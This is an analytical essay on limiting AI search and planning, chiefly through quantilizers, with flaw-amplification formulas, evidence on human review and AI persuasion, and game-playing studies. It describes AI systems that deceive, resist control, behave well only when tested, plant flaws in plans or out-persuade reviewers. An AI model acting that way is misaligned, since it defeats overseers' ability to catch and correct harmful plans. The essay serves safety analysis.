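In a 2024 article in *Science*, "Regulating advanced artificial agents", Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell proposed limiting AI planning by law. They focused on *long-term planning agents*, especially those that plan over long periods far better than people. They argued that an agent built to maximise its reward has a strong incentive to stop people from ever withholding that reward, and that other long-term planners have similar reasons to deceive people and resist control. They also thought tests were unlikely to reveal this in a sufficiently capable agent, which might recognise a test and behave well until it was over. They therefore wanted governments to ban developers from building such agents and to control the resources needed to make them.

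The ban remains a proposal, and developers have moved in the opposite direction. In early 2025, Bengio and colleagues described the leading companies as increasingly focused on general agents that plan and act on their own. The researchers still argued for an alternative to such agents, but also offered Scientist AI as a guardrail in case society built powerful agents anyway.

*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) would base regulation on how autonomously agents operate rather than on their planning horizon. It still finds the case against ever developing long-term planning agents compelling, and warns that language models with strong reasoning could eventually lead to them. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes regulating agency itself.

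A limit on how long a system may act without a person's approval would be easier to enforce than a limit on how far ahead it may plan. An inspector can check the first from the system's logs, but can't easily tell how far ahead the system was planning. A ban on long-term planners might also miss an agent that someone builds with a program that repeatedly prompts a short-horizon model for the next step.

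## Whether the limits remove hidden flaws or only make them rarer

A planner without permission to edit patient records can't delete them, however well a deletion would score. Most of the other limits don't rule anything out. They only change how often a flawed plan comes up, and for a quantilizer the change has an exact formula. If a flaw $F$ occurs with probability $P(F)$ in people's plans, then, leaving aside ties at the cut-off, it occurs in the quantilizer's plans with probability

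$$Q(F) = P(F) \times \frac{\text{share of flawed plans that score in the top } q}{q}.$$

The rate of flawed plans rises by the full factor of $1/q$ only if every flawed plan scores in the top fraction. Selection can also make a flaw rarer, for instance if careless managers write plans that are both flawed and low-scoring.

### What happens to each kind of flaw

The table applies the formula to a quantilizer that samples from the top 1% of plans.

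| Hidden flaw | Rate in managers' plans | Rate in the quantilizer's plans |
|---|---|---|
| No manager would ever propose it | 0 | 0 |
| Rare, and always high-scoring | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Common, with no effect on the score | 5% | 5% |
| Common, and a tenth of the flawed plans reach the top 1% | 5% | 50% |
| Present in every plan in the top 1% | 1% or more | 100% |

A quantilizer never proposes a plan with a flaw that has zero probability in its base distribution, whereas an unlimited search would return such a plan if it scored highest. A file of real plans gives zero probability to any flaw that none of its plans contain, but a language model still gives such flaws some probability.

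Quantilizers are designed for rare, high-scoring flaws. The row in the table matches the earlier example of a change to the referral software that drops cancer patients. If 100 hospitals each adopt one of the system's plans a week, they will adopt about five with this flaw a year. Managers working without the system would adopt one about every 19 years. Whether five a year is tolerable depends mostly on whether a hospital can notice the harm and undo it, since a lower rate only delays permanent harm.

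Limits on selection do little about mistakes that people often make. For example, managers who plan extra operations may forget that the patients need recovery beds. A forecast that counts only operations will rate plans with this mistake higher, because they include more operations than the hospital can carry out.

In the worst case, every high-scoring plan is harmful, as when every plan in the top 1% purges the waiting list. The guarantee of at most 100 times the human rate then gives no protection, because 100 times 1% is 100%. Lowering $q$ doesn't help. The hospital has to change the score or make $q$ much larger.

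Common flaws are the easiest to find by checking. If half the plans in the top 1% are flawed, and experts can recognise the flaw by spending several days on each plan, then checking 20 plans will almost certainly reveal it. The same check has only a 2% chance of finding a flaw that occurs in one of every 1,000 plans. A hospital therefore needs both a careful audit of high-scoring plans and a limit on selection, because each deals with flaws that the other misses.

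All these figures depend on the generator sampling at random from the base distribution. A generator with aims of its own might instead write ordinary plans whenever it seemed to be under test, and put the same flaw into all 1,000 drafts when the request concerned the referral software. Picking at random from the top 1% would then return a flawed plan every time. Training on human text doesn't rule this out. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), by Rob Bensinger, argues that a system able to imitate people at very hard tasks would probably not work internally the way a person does, just as a good model of clouds does not have to be a cloud.

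### When a person picks from a shortlist

A manager who chooses from a shortlist also selects, which is why a list of five raised the earlier limit from $1/q$ to $5/q$. The same reasoning covers a list of any length. Suppose the system draws $k$ plans $x_1, \dots, x_k$ independently from the quantilizer's distribution $Q$, and a manager picks one by any rule at all. The manager can pick plan $x$ only if it is on the list, so

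$$\Pr(\text{pick } x) \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{k} \Pr(x_i = x) \;=\; k\,Q(x) \;\le\; \frac{k}{q}\,P(x).$$

The combined amplification factor is therefore at most $k/q$. The same argument works for a whole class of flawed plans. With a base rate of 1 in 100,000, $q = 0.01$ and a shortlist of ten, the probability that the manager adopts a flawed plan is at most 1 in 100 per decision.

The actual rate depends on how the manager chooses. A manager who picks from the list at random adopts a flawed plan once in 1,000 decisions, the same rate as with no list. One who always prefers a flawed plan adopts one in nearly 1 in 100 decisions, which is the upper limit. A shortlist of ten is therefore safer than no list only if the manager would choose a flawed plan on it less than one time in ten.

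The number $k$ counts every plan the manager considers, not just those on the final list. A manager who rejects nine lists of ten plans each and chooses from a tenth list has considered 100 plans, so the limit rises to 1 in 10.

Now suppose a reviewer checks every plan on the list first. If the reviewer catches a share $c$ of the flawed plans that people write, the limit on the rate of adopted flaws becomes

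$$\frac{k}{q}\,(1-c)\,P(F).$$

In the example, a reviewer who catches half the flawed plans lowers the limit from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200, and one who catches 90% lowers it to 1 in 1,000. A reviewer would have to catch 99.9% to lower it to the managers' own rate of 1 in 100,000.

Review helps much less if the flawed plans that reach the shortlist are also the most appealing. Suppose the reviewer always catches the 90% of flawed plans that are clumsy and never catches the 10% that are persuasive. If the score partly rewards persuasive writing, perhaps only the persuasive ones reach the top 1%. About one shortlist in 1,000 then contains a flawed plan. The limit of 1 in 1,000 still holds, but the reviewer catches none of these flawed plans, because the selection has already discarded every plan the reviewer would have caught. A designer who assumed that the reviewer would catch 90% of them would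 underestimate the risk by a factor of ten.

An unlimited search makes this much worse. It can find the flawed plan that reviewers are least likely to catch and propose it every time, so a catch rate measured on ordinary plans is almost useless for predicting how often reviewers would catch the flaws in its proposals. The robot verifiers in the earlier experiments likewise missed more unsafe actions when they had more candidates to choose from.

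### How well people judge proposals

The formula needs a realistic catch rate, but there is little direct evidence about how often people notice hidden flaws in AI-written plans. The closest evidence is on how well experts judge AI-written research proposals. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 experiment proposals written by a language model. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores.

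On first reading, researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. If there was a right answer and their mistakes were independent, each picked the better proposal about 62% of the time. After discussion, they agreed on 68% of the judgments they felt strongly confident about, but on only 49% of all judgments.

The study's headline figure for human accuracy, 77%, applies to 92 pairs of proposals that Baig and colleagues kept because one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. A manager with a quantilizer's shortlist probably has a harder choice, because all the plans come from the same narrow range of scores. The figures for less clear-cut pairs are therefore a better guide to the manager's accuracy.

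These researchers had 90 minutes to read 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* doubted that this was enough time to form a considered opinion. The recorded discussions partly support the objection. In 17% of disagreements one researcher had misread the proposal, in 6% both found the text confusing, and in 9% one didn't know of relevant earlier work. More time and clearer writing could prevent many of these disagreements. Another 23% came from different expectations about how the experiment would turn out, and 21% from different views of what makes a proposal valuable. Familiar plans might reduce disagreement about outcomes, since a hospital can look up what happened when others tried something similar.

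The study measured agreement, not whether the proposals would have worked. It also included no planted flaws for the researchers to find, so it doesn't show how often people catch them. It suggests that a quick human choice between similar plans is mostly random. A manager who picks at random adds nothing to the quantilizer's risk but also removes little of it.

Handing the review to another AI would not have solved the problem in August 2026. The best model tested, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels on 60% of the 92 pairs, and most models did about as well as chance. Models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to.

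### Limiting the pitch as well as the plan

A persuasive case for a flawed plan is more dangerous than noise, because it pushes everyone who reads it in the same direction. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, in which AI systems and human persuaders tried to change people's minds in text conversations. The AI systems moved opinions further, even though the humans included 56 elite debaters, who chose the topics and spent about eight hours preparing. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

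The AI's advantage came largely from volume. It averaged 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over debaters who had trained against it fell from 4.1 percentage points to zero. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

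The people in these experiments were members of the public discussing politics, not managers reviewing plans in their own field, and the AI had instructions to persuade. But people who knew more about the issue were only slightly less susceptible. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among them and 7.0 points among those who knew less. A plan generator might also learn to persuade without instructions, if its training rewards plans that managers approve.

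The persuasion result exposes a gap in the $k/q$ limit, which covers only text that the system draws from the base distribution. If the quantilizer picks a plan and another program writes the argument for it, nothing restricts how persuasive that argument is. The reviewer's catch rate, measured on plans written and presented by people, may no longer apply.

The hospital could close the gap by having the system generate each plan and its summary together, as one human-like document. A simpler rule would give every plan a summary of the same modest length under fixed headings, such as cost, staff needed and which patients would wait longer. The manager would also read the full plan, but the system could not argue for it in conversation. Leaving a flaw out of a short summary is as easy as burying it in a long one, so this rule only stops the system from making a plan more persuasive by writing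 more about it.

Waiting before approving a plan may help too. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They didn't measure how much remained after a few days, a delay a hospital could manage.

### Whether powerful plans are dangerous whoever finds them

The calculations for rare flaws assume that most high-scoring plans are sound. Several researchers associated with MIRI think this is false for very hard tasks. Bensinger imagines drawing a plan at random from all the plans anyone could write down, knowing only that it would achieve a superhumanly ambitious goal, such as building a fast simulation of a human brain. He argues that carrying it out would very probably kill everyone. A project that hard usually requires knowledge and technology that could do many other dangerous things. A plan is also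 more likely to succeed if it involves gathering as many resources as possible and removing threats. People are a potential threat, and they depend on resources that could be used for the plan.

According to MIRI, the danger is in the plans themselves, whether an agent, a search program or a random draw produces them. People feel safe with human plans because those plans are weak, or because the people who make them share a human psychology.

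*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a partly fictionalised conversation with the researcher John Wentworth, applies the argument to a system that only writes plans for people to inspect. Suppose someone asks it how to cure cancer. Most plans fail, and most of those that work involve acquiring power. Most ways of acquiring power are bad for people, because human values are complicated and few plans happen to respect them. The person inspecting the plans would have to recognise the bad ones reliably and read a great many before reaching a good one.

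Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that inspection could work at all. His *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster, argues that if people can foresee all the effects of an AI's plan, the AI is much weaker than they are in that area. A plan that achieves something they could not must rely on facts they don't know, so they can't check it with what they already know.

This is a serious problem for quantilizers. If one human-like plan in a billion would complete some project, the system needs a $q$ of about one in a billion to propose a working plan reliably. It may then make a flaw up to a billion times more likely, so the limit gives no useful protection. The risk then depends on the share of working plans that are harmful. If nearly all of them are, the system is in the worst case from the table, where everything that scores well does harm.

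But the argument about random plans doesn't show that this share is high for human-like plans. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* saw a significant gap between the formal claim about random plans and the conclusions drawn from it. A quantilizer draws only from plans that people might propose, and those tend to avoid killing the neighbours for reasons unrelated to the score. Bensinger accepts that a solution could take this form, and says we need a system that samples from a much narrower space of plans that are still powerful but far less dangerous. The disagreement is over whether anyone can build such a system, and whether the very few human-like plans that succeed at something no person has done are still mostly harmless.

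The argument also doesn't show how hard a task has to be before its plans become dangerous. A commenter on the cancer conversation replaced "cure cancer" with other tasks, from beating a chess grandmaster to taking over the galaxy. The reasoning has the same structure each time, but it clearly fails for chess. Another commenter guessed that the danger depends on how difficult the task is and how closely it involves the rest of the world. Booking operating theatres, which hospitals already do without seizing power, involves the world but isn't very difficult.

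Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, rejects the claim about inspection. He argues in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that checking a solution is much easier than finding one in almost every area of research and development. He also denies that safety depends on a single enormous act that people can't check. He thinks AI systems could help earlier and in smaller ways, by suggesting ideas, noticing problems with them and proposing changes.

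Wentworth replies in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* that this intuition comes from NP, a special class of mathematical problems whose solutions are easy to check by definition. The low agreement among researchers in *TASTE* supports him to some extent, since it shows that experts find it hard to judge even a short research proposal before anyone has run the experiment. But those researchers had only ten minutes of reading to go on, and research and development normally includes trying things out.

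The best argument for limiting search requires only that sound plans greatly outnumber flawed ones before review, even if checking them is hard. Suppose a reviewer approves every sound plan and catches 99% of harmful ones. If one proposal in 1,000 is harmful, about one approved plan in 100,000 will be. If only one proposal in 1,000 is sound and the rest are harmful, the same reviewer approves about ten harmful plans for every sound one. Limiting search can make harmful proposals rare, as in the first case, and it also keeps plans familiar enough that a high catch rate is plausible.

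This argument seems stronger than MIRI's for tasks that competent people sometimes accomplish. People's successful plans for such tasks are mostly not disasters, and a moderate $q$ is enough to find them. But if practically no human plan would succeed at a task, the limit has to be so loose that MIRI's argument largely holds.

Christiano expects early systems to get around this by combining many smaller tasks, each with quick feedback, into large projects. Suppose a project needs 1,000 smaller plans, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of a hidden flaw. Without review, the chance that at least one flawed plan gets through is 63%. With the reviewer who catches 99% of flawed plans, it falls to about 1%. Neither figure includes harm that arises only when the plans are combined, as with the five removal rules.

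## What limited search costs in usefulness

What a limit on search costs depends on how much better the best plans are than ordinary ones. Suppose the quality of managers' plans follows a normal distribution and the score measures quality perfectly. A quantilizer's average plan then beats the average human plan by

$$\frac{\varphi(z_q)}{q}$$

standard deviations, where $z_q$ is the cut-off for the top fraction $q$ and $\varphi(z_q)$ is the height of the normal curve at that point.

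| Fraction $q$ | Quality if normally distributed (standard deviations above average) | Quality if heavy-tailed (multiple of average) | Limit on hidden harm (multiple of human level) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.76 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 0.0001 | 3.96 | 100 | 10,000 |

If the quality of plans is normally distributed, selecting from the top tenth raises average quality by 1.76 standard deviations, about as much as asking 16 managers for a plan and keeping the best. The next three tenfold reductions in $q$ add only 0.91, 0.70 and 0.59, while the permitted harm grows tenfold each time. When the score is imperfect, each gain is multiplied by the score's correlation with true value. For the hospital's forecasts that correlation is 0.71, which is why the earlier benefits were 1.2, 1.9 and 2.4 weeks.

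The number of drafts the system needs for each plan also grows as $1/q$. If writing and scoring a draft costs a dollar, lowering $q$ from 0.1 to 0.01 adds $90 per plan, and lowering it again to 0.001 adds another $900 for a smaller improvement.

Strong selection is worth much more when quality is heavy-tailed, as it may be for research ideas. The third column of the table assumes that the share of ideas worth more than $x$ falls in proportion to $1/x^2$. The quantilizer's average idea is then worth $1/\sqrt{q}$ times the average human idea. If people's ideas have hidden costs averaging 1% of the average idea's value, the guaranteed value is

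$$\frac{1}{\sqrt q} - \frac{0.01}{q}.$$

The guarantee is 3.1 at $q = 0.1$ but 25 at $q = 1/2{,}500$, so a cautious designer who stays at 0.1 gives up almost 90% of what the system could guarantee. With normally distributed quality and an average hidden cost of 0.01 standard deviations, the best fraction is about 3%.

Even with heavy tails, $q$ can be too small. As $q$ shrinks, the permitted harm grows in proportion to $1/q$, while quality grows more slowly for any distribution with a finite average. The permitted harm therefore eventually exceeds the quality, unless people's plans have no hidden costs. The designer also sees only scores, and a few scores far above the rest could come from either excellent plans or the heavy-tailed errors that make strong selection useless.

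### Strength and human-likeness in chess and Go

In games, researchers can measure the tradeoff between playing like a person and playing well by counting how often a program chooses the move that a person chose and how often it wins.

Limiting the chess engine Stockfish to looking fewer moves ahead made it play worse without making it play more like a person. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) tested 15 versions of the engine, each with a different limit on search depth. The stronger versions were the best at predicting the moves of people at almost every level, including weak players. For a planner, a short lookahead also rules out plans that need preparation.

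Maia is a family of models that learn from human chess games to predict a person's next move without searching ahead. The models play worse than the stronger players they copy, because those players calculate several moves ahead.

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, added a search that stays close to the human model. The program explores possible continuations, and in each position it next tries the move $a$ with the highest value of

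$$V(a) + c\,\tau(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{N(a)+1}.$$

Here $V(a)$ is the move's estimated value, $\tau(a)$ is the probability that the human model gives it, $N(a)$ is how often the program has tried it, and $N$ is the total number of tries. A large $c$ keeps the program close to human play, while a small $c$ makes its choices depend mostly on the estimated values.

The best Maia model the researchers used predicted 53.2% of the moves made by players at its level. Adding search with $c = 2$ raised this to 54.3%, but at $c = 0.5$ it fell to 52.4%. In Go, accuracy rose from 57.8% to 58.5% and then fell to 57.1%. The programs with search also won more than 85% of their games against programs that only imitated people. Up to a point, search made the programs both stronger and more human-like, and only beyond that point did greater strength come with less human-like play. The researchers measured strength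 against the imitation programs, not against people.

Later work suggests that strong players mostly choose among moves that a model of human play would also consider. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced the current version of Maia, which predicts 57.1% of moves in fast online games. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) used Maia to pick the 16 most plausible moves in each position and a chess engine to evaluate only those. A small network then combined Maia's predictions with the engine's evaluations. For players rated above 3000, close to the top of the human range, this raised the accuracy of move predictions in fast games from 60.1% to 66.1%.

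The move that these players made was among the 16 candidates 99.7% of the time. This is weak evidence that a human-like shortlist loses little usefulness, because a typical chess position has only 30 to 40 legal moves, so a list of 16 is a mild restriction. Even at that rate, a player who makes 40 moves in a game would choose a move from outside the list in about one game in nine.

### Where staying close to people helps

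A program can become very strong at chess and Go by playing against itself, but this is much less reliable when success depends on how other people respond. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe and usually need one another's support to win. Jacob and colleagues tested a program on a version in which players cannot talk, penalizing its search for KL divergence from a model of human play. With a fairly strong penalty, the program predicted people's moves as well as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much. With a much weaker penalty, it scored about 5% more than a search with no penalty and predicted people's moves better than that search did.

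Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues then ran 200 games with 62 people for *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022). Each game had one program and six people, who did not know which player was the program. Seven equally good players would each average a score of 14.3%.

| Program | Training | Average score | Rank among 43 regular participants |
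|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a penalty for leaving human play | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | The same, with a weaker penalty for some simulated players | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Best response to a human imitator | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play without human data | 13% | 32 |

The margins of error are three or four percentage points, so the tournament doesn't show that Diplodocus was better than the best people. But DORA clearly did worse, even though it does very well against copies of itself. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which program was which, and all three named a Diplodocus agent as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

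The penalty on Diplodocus's own moves was very weak after the first turn, and the program modelled the other players as staying closer to human habits than it did. Much of its advantage therefore probably came from predicting people well, which a planner could do without proposing typical plans. A hospital planner, for instance, needs to predict how surgeons will react to a new rota, whether or not a manager would have thought of that rota.

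The results are more mixed in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other hints. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) paired 56 people of varying skill with partners they didn't know. Out of 25 points, they averaged 17.2 with a program that stayed close to human play, 16.7 with a program that trained against a human imitator but didn't have this restriction, and 14.5 with a human expert. The difference between the two programs was well within the margin of error. Expert players did best with other experts, scoring 23.1, but scored only 19.3 with the restricted program. In a second experiment, experts who played repeatedly with both programs scored 22.2 with the restricted one and 21.2 with the other, a suggestive but inconclusive difference.

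Training the Hanabi program took about 240,000 recorded games, and no hospital has that many comparable plans. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), a later Hanabi benchmark, calls for methods that make better use of limited human data.

A plan can also be too good for the people who have to carry it out. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) studied this in chess by pairing strong programs with a weak, human-like partner. In one version of the game, a coin toss before each move decided which of them played it. In the other, the strong program chose the type of piece and the partner chose the move. The researchers built programs that accounted for the partner's habits and matched them against teams led by Leela, a superhuman engine.

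One such program scored 66% of the points in the coin-toss game, but only 14% when it played Leela without a partner. Another scored 60% in the piece-choosing game and 0.5% without a partner. Being weaker was not enough to help, since a team led by the weak model lost. Some of the advantage in the coin-toss game came from leading the opposing team's weak player into mistakes, so a program that understands people well can also use that understanding against them.

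### A move that people would almost never play

The best-known example of a move that a human-like limit can exclude is AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016. Google DeepMind puts the chance of anyone playing it at 1 in 10,000. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ would play such a move at most once in 1,000 tries, and one with $q = 0.01$ at most once in 100. To play it every time, the system would need $q = 0.0001$ and a score that ranked the move above almost all others. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, wrote in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that the move showed AI was ready to start on real scientific problems.

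Two games later, Lee won with a move that had the same odds of being played. People find such moves, so they are in the base distribution, but a limit keeps the system from finding them much more often than people do. The great majority of moves that a person would play once in 10,000 times are presumably bad. AlphaGo could trust its own evaluation because the rules of Go determine who has won and it could test that evaluation over millions of games, but a system planning a hospital's year has no way to run millions of trials.

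### When a checker makes typical plans unnecessary

A reliable checker removes most of the reason for limiting search. If it catches practically every flawed plan, even an extremely small $q$ is safe, because the checker rejects bad candidates no matter how many the system proposes.

Mathematics is the clearest case. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 AI-generated results, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). They include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which had been open since 2002 and implies that many optimization problems are hard even to solve approximately. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, told Aaronson that the AI's version "invents a completely new bizarre code" and called it "alien craziness". (A code here is a way of storing information with built-in redundancy.) Almost nobody had understood the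 proof when Aaronson wrote, but Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, had verified it. Another result, a faster way to multiply matrices, takes a completely different approach from earlier records.

A month later, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a claim about functions closely tied to the prime numbers. Aaronson (2026) reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the Lean proof runs to 17.4 million lines. Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 20 months. A rule that proofs must resemble what mathematicians would write, or be short enough for them to judge, would have excluded this proof.

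It is harder to say whether people would have reached the same results by more familiar methods. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes three researchers who hurried to publish a major result in the same field before the AI proof appeared. Their result was weaker than the AI's, and one of them had spent seven years on related problems. Moshkovitz still thinks there may be a more natural proof of the full conjecture. In this case, insisting on human-like proofs might have delayed the result by years rather than prevented it.

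Only some of OpenAI's results came with Lean proofs. The day after the release, the company withdrew three papers and corrected 14 others because of sign errors, according to the Chinese news article *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (Huxiu, 2026). A complete formal check would have caught such errors.

A checker covers only what someone has specified. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people must still check that the statement means what they intended. Software tests are weaker, since a program can pass every test and still contain a security hole. A hospital plan has no comparable check, and its results are known only a year later, provided someone measures them.

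Many tasks have some parts that are easy to check and others that are not. Once managers have decided which patients go first and how many operations of each type the hospital needs, a computer can search without limit for the best timetable, because it can easily check that no surgeon is in two theatres at once and that every urgent patient has a date. The rules about who goes first can't be checked this way, so the hospital should limit the search for those rules.

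### The pressure to loosen the limit

In the earlier example, where one plan in 100,000 is catastrophic, the sudden failure that Demski and Garrabrant worry about could come without warning. Suppose the hospital adopts 50 plans a year and lowers $q$ every January.

| Year | Fraction $q$ | Benefit of a sound plan (weeks) | Benefit after catastrophes (weeks) | Chance of a catastrophe that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
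| 1 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 0.01 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 5% |
| 3 | 0.001 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 39% |

After two years, there is about a 95% chance that nothing has gone wrong. The third step destroys most of the value, but it looks like an easy decision because the managers have seen the benefit rise by more than half with no apparent harm. Even if they take it, the hospital will more likely than not get through the third year without a catastrophe, and the managers will conclude that they were right.

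Competition makes this worse. If 100 hospitals used the system at different settings, those with the loosest limits would mostly top the performance tables, except for the few that had just had a disaster. A manager who kept $q$ at 0.1 would have to explain why the hospital was doing worse than its neighbours. A developer whose competitors sell a less restricted planner faces the same pressure. Laboratory researchers can see true value peak and then decline under best-of-n because they measure it on every sample, but a hospital sees mostly the rising part of the curve.

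A good record is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If 50 plans in a row turn out to be sound, the hospital can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 6% of such plans are flawed. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 sound plans, or 60 years at 50 a year. The hospital should therefore choose $q$ from an estimate of the possible harm before seeing any results, and lower $q$ only after learning something new about the flaws, for example from a careful audit of high-scoring plans. Better results are not a reason to lower $q$, because they would appear whether or not the change was safe. It would also help if $q$ were controlled by someone whose performance doesn't depend on it.

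### Tasks in the useful middle

Limited search is most useful for tasks that people sometimes do very well but often don't. Suppose a share $p$ of human plans would do the job well, and the score can pick them out. Setting $q = p$ then makes almost every proposal good, but hidden harm can rise to up to $1/p$ times the human level. If one manager in ten can write a really good discharge procedure, the factor is only 10. For tasks at which almost nobody succeeds, the factor is too large for the limit to protect anyone.

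Plans also have to vary enough in quality for selection to be worthwhile, and the score has to reflect most of what makes a plan good.

Scheduling staff, deciding the order in which a clinic sees patients, planning lessons and maintaining ordinary software plausibly meet these conditions. Experienced people can do these tasks well, but they sometimes get tired, run out of time or face unfamiliar problems. Every week, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ and an accurate score would produce plans that are on average better than about 95% of what people write. None would be a plan that people would almost never propose, like AlphaGo's move 37, but they could still be a large improvement for a hospital where most plans are average.
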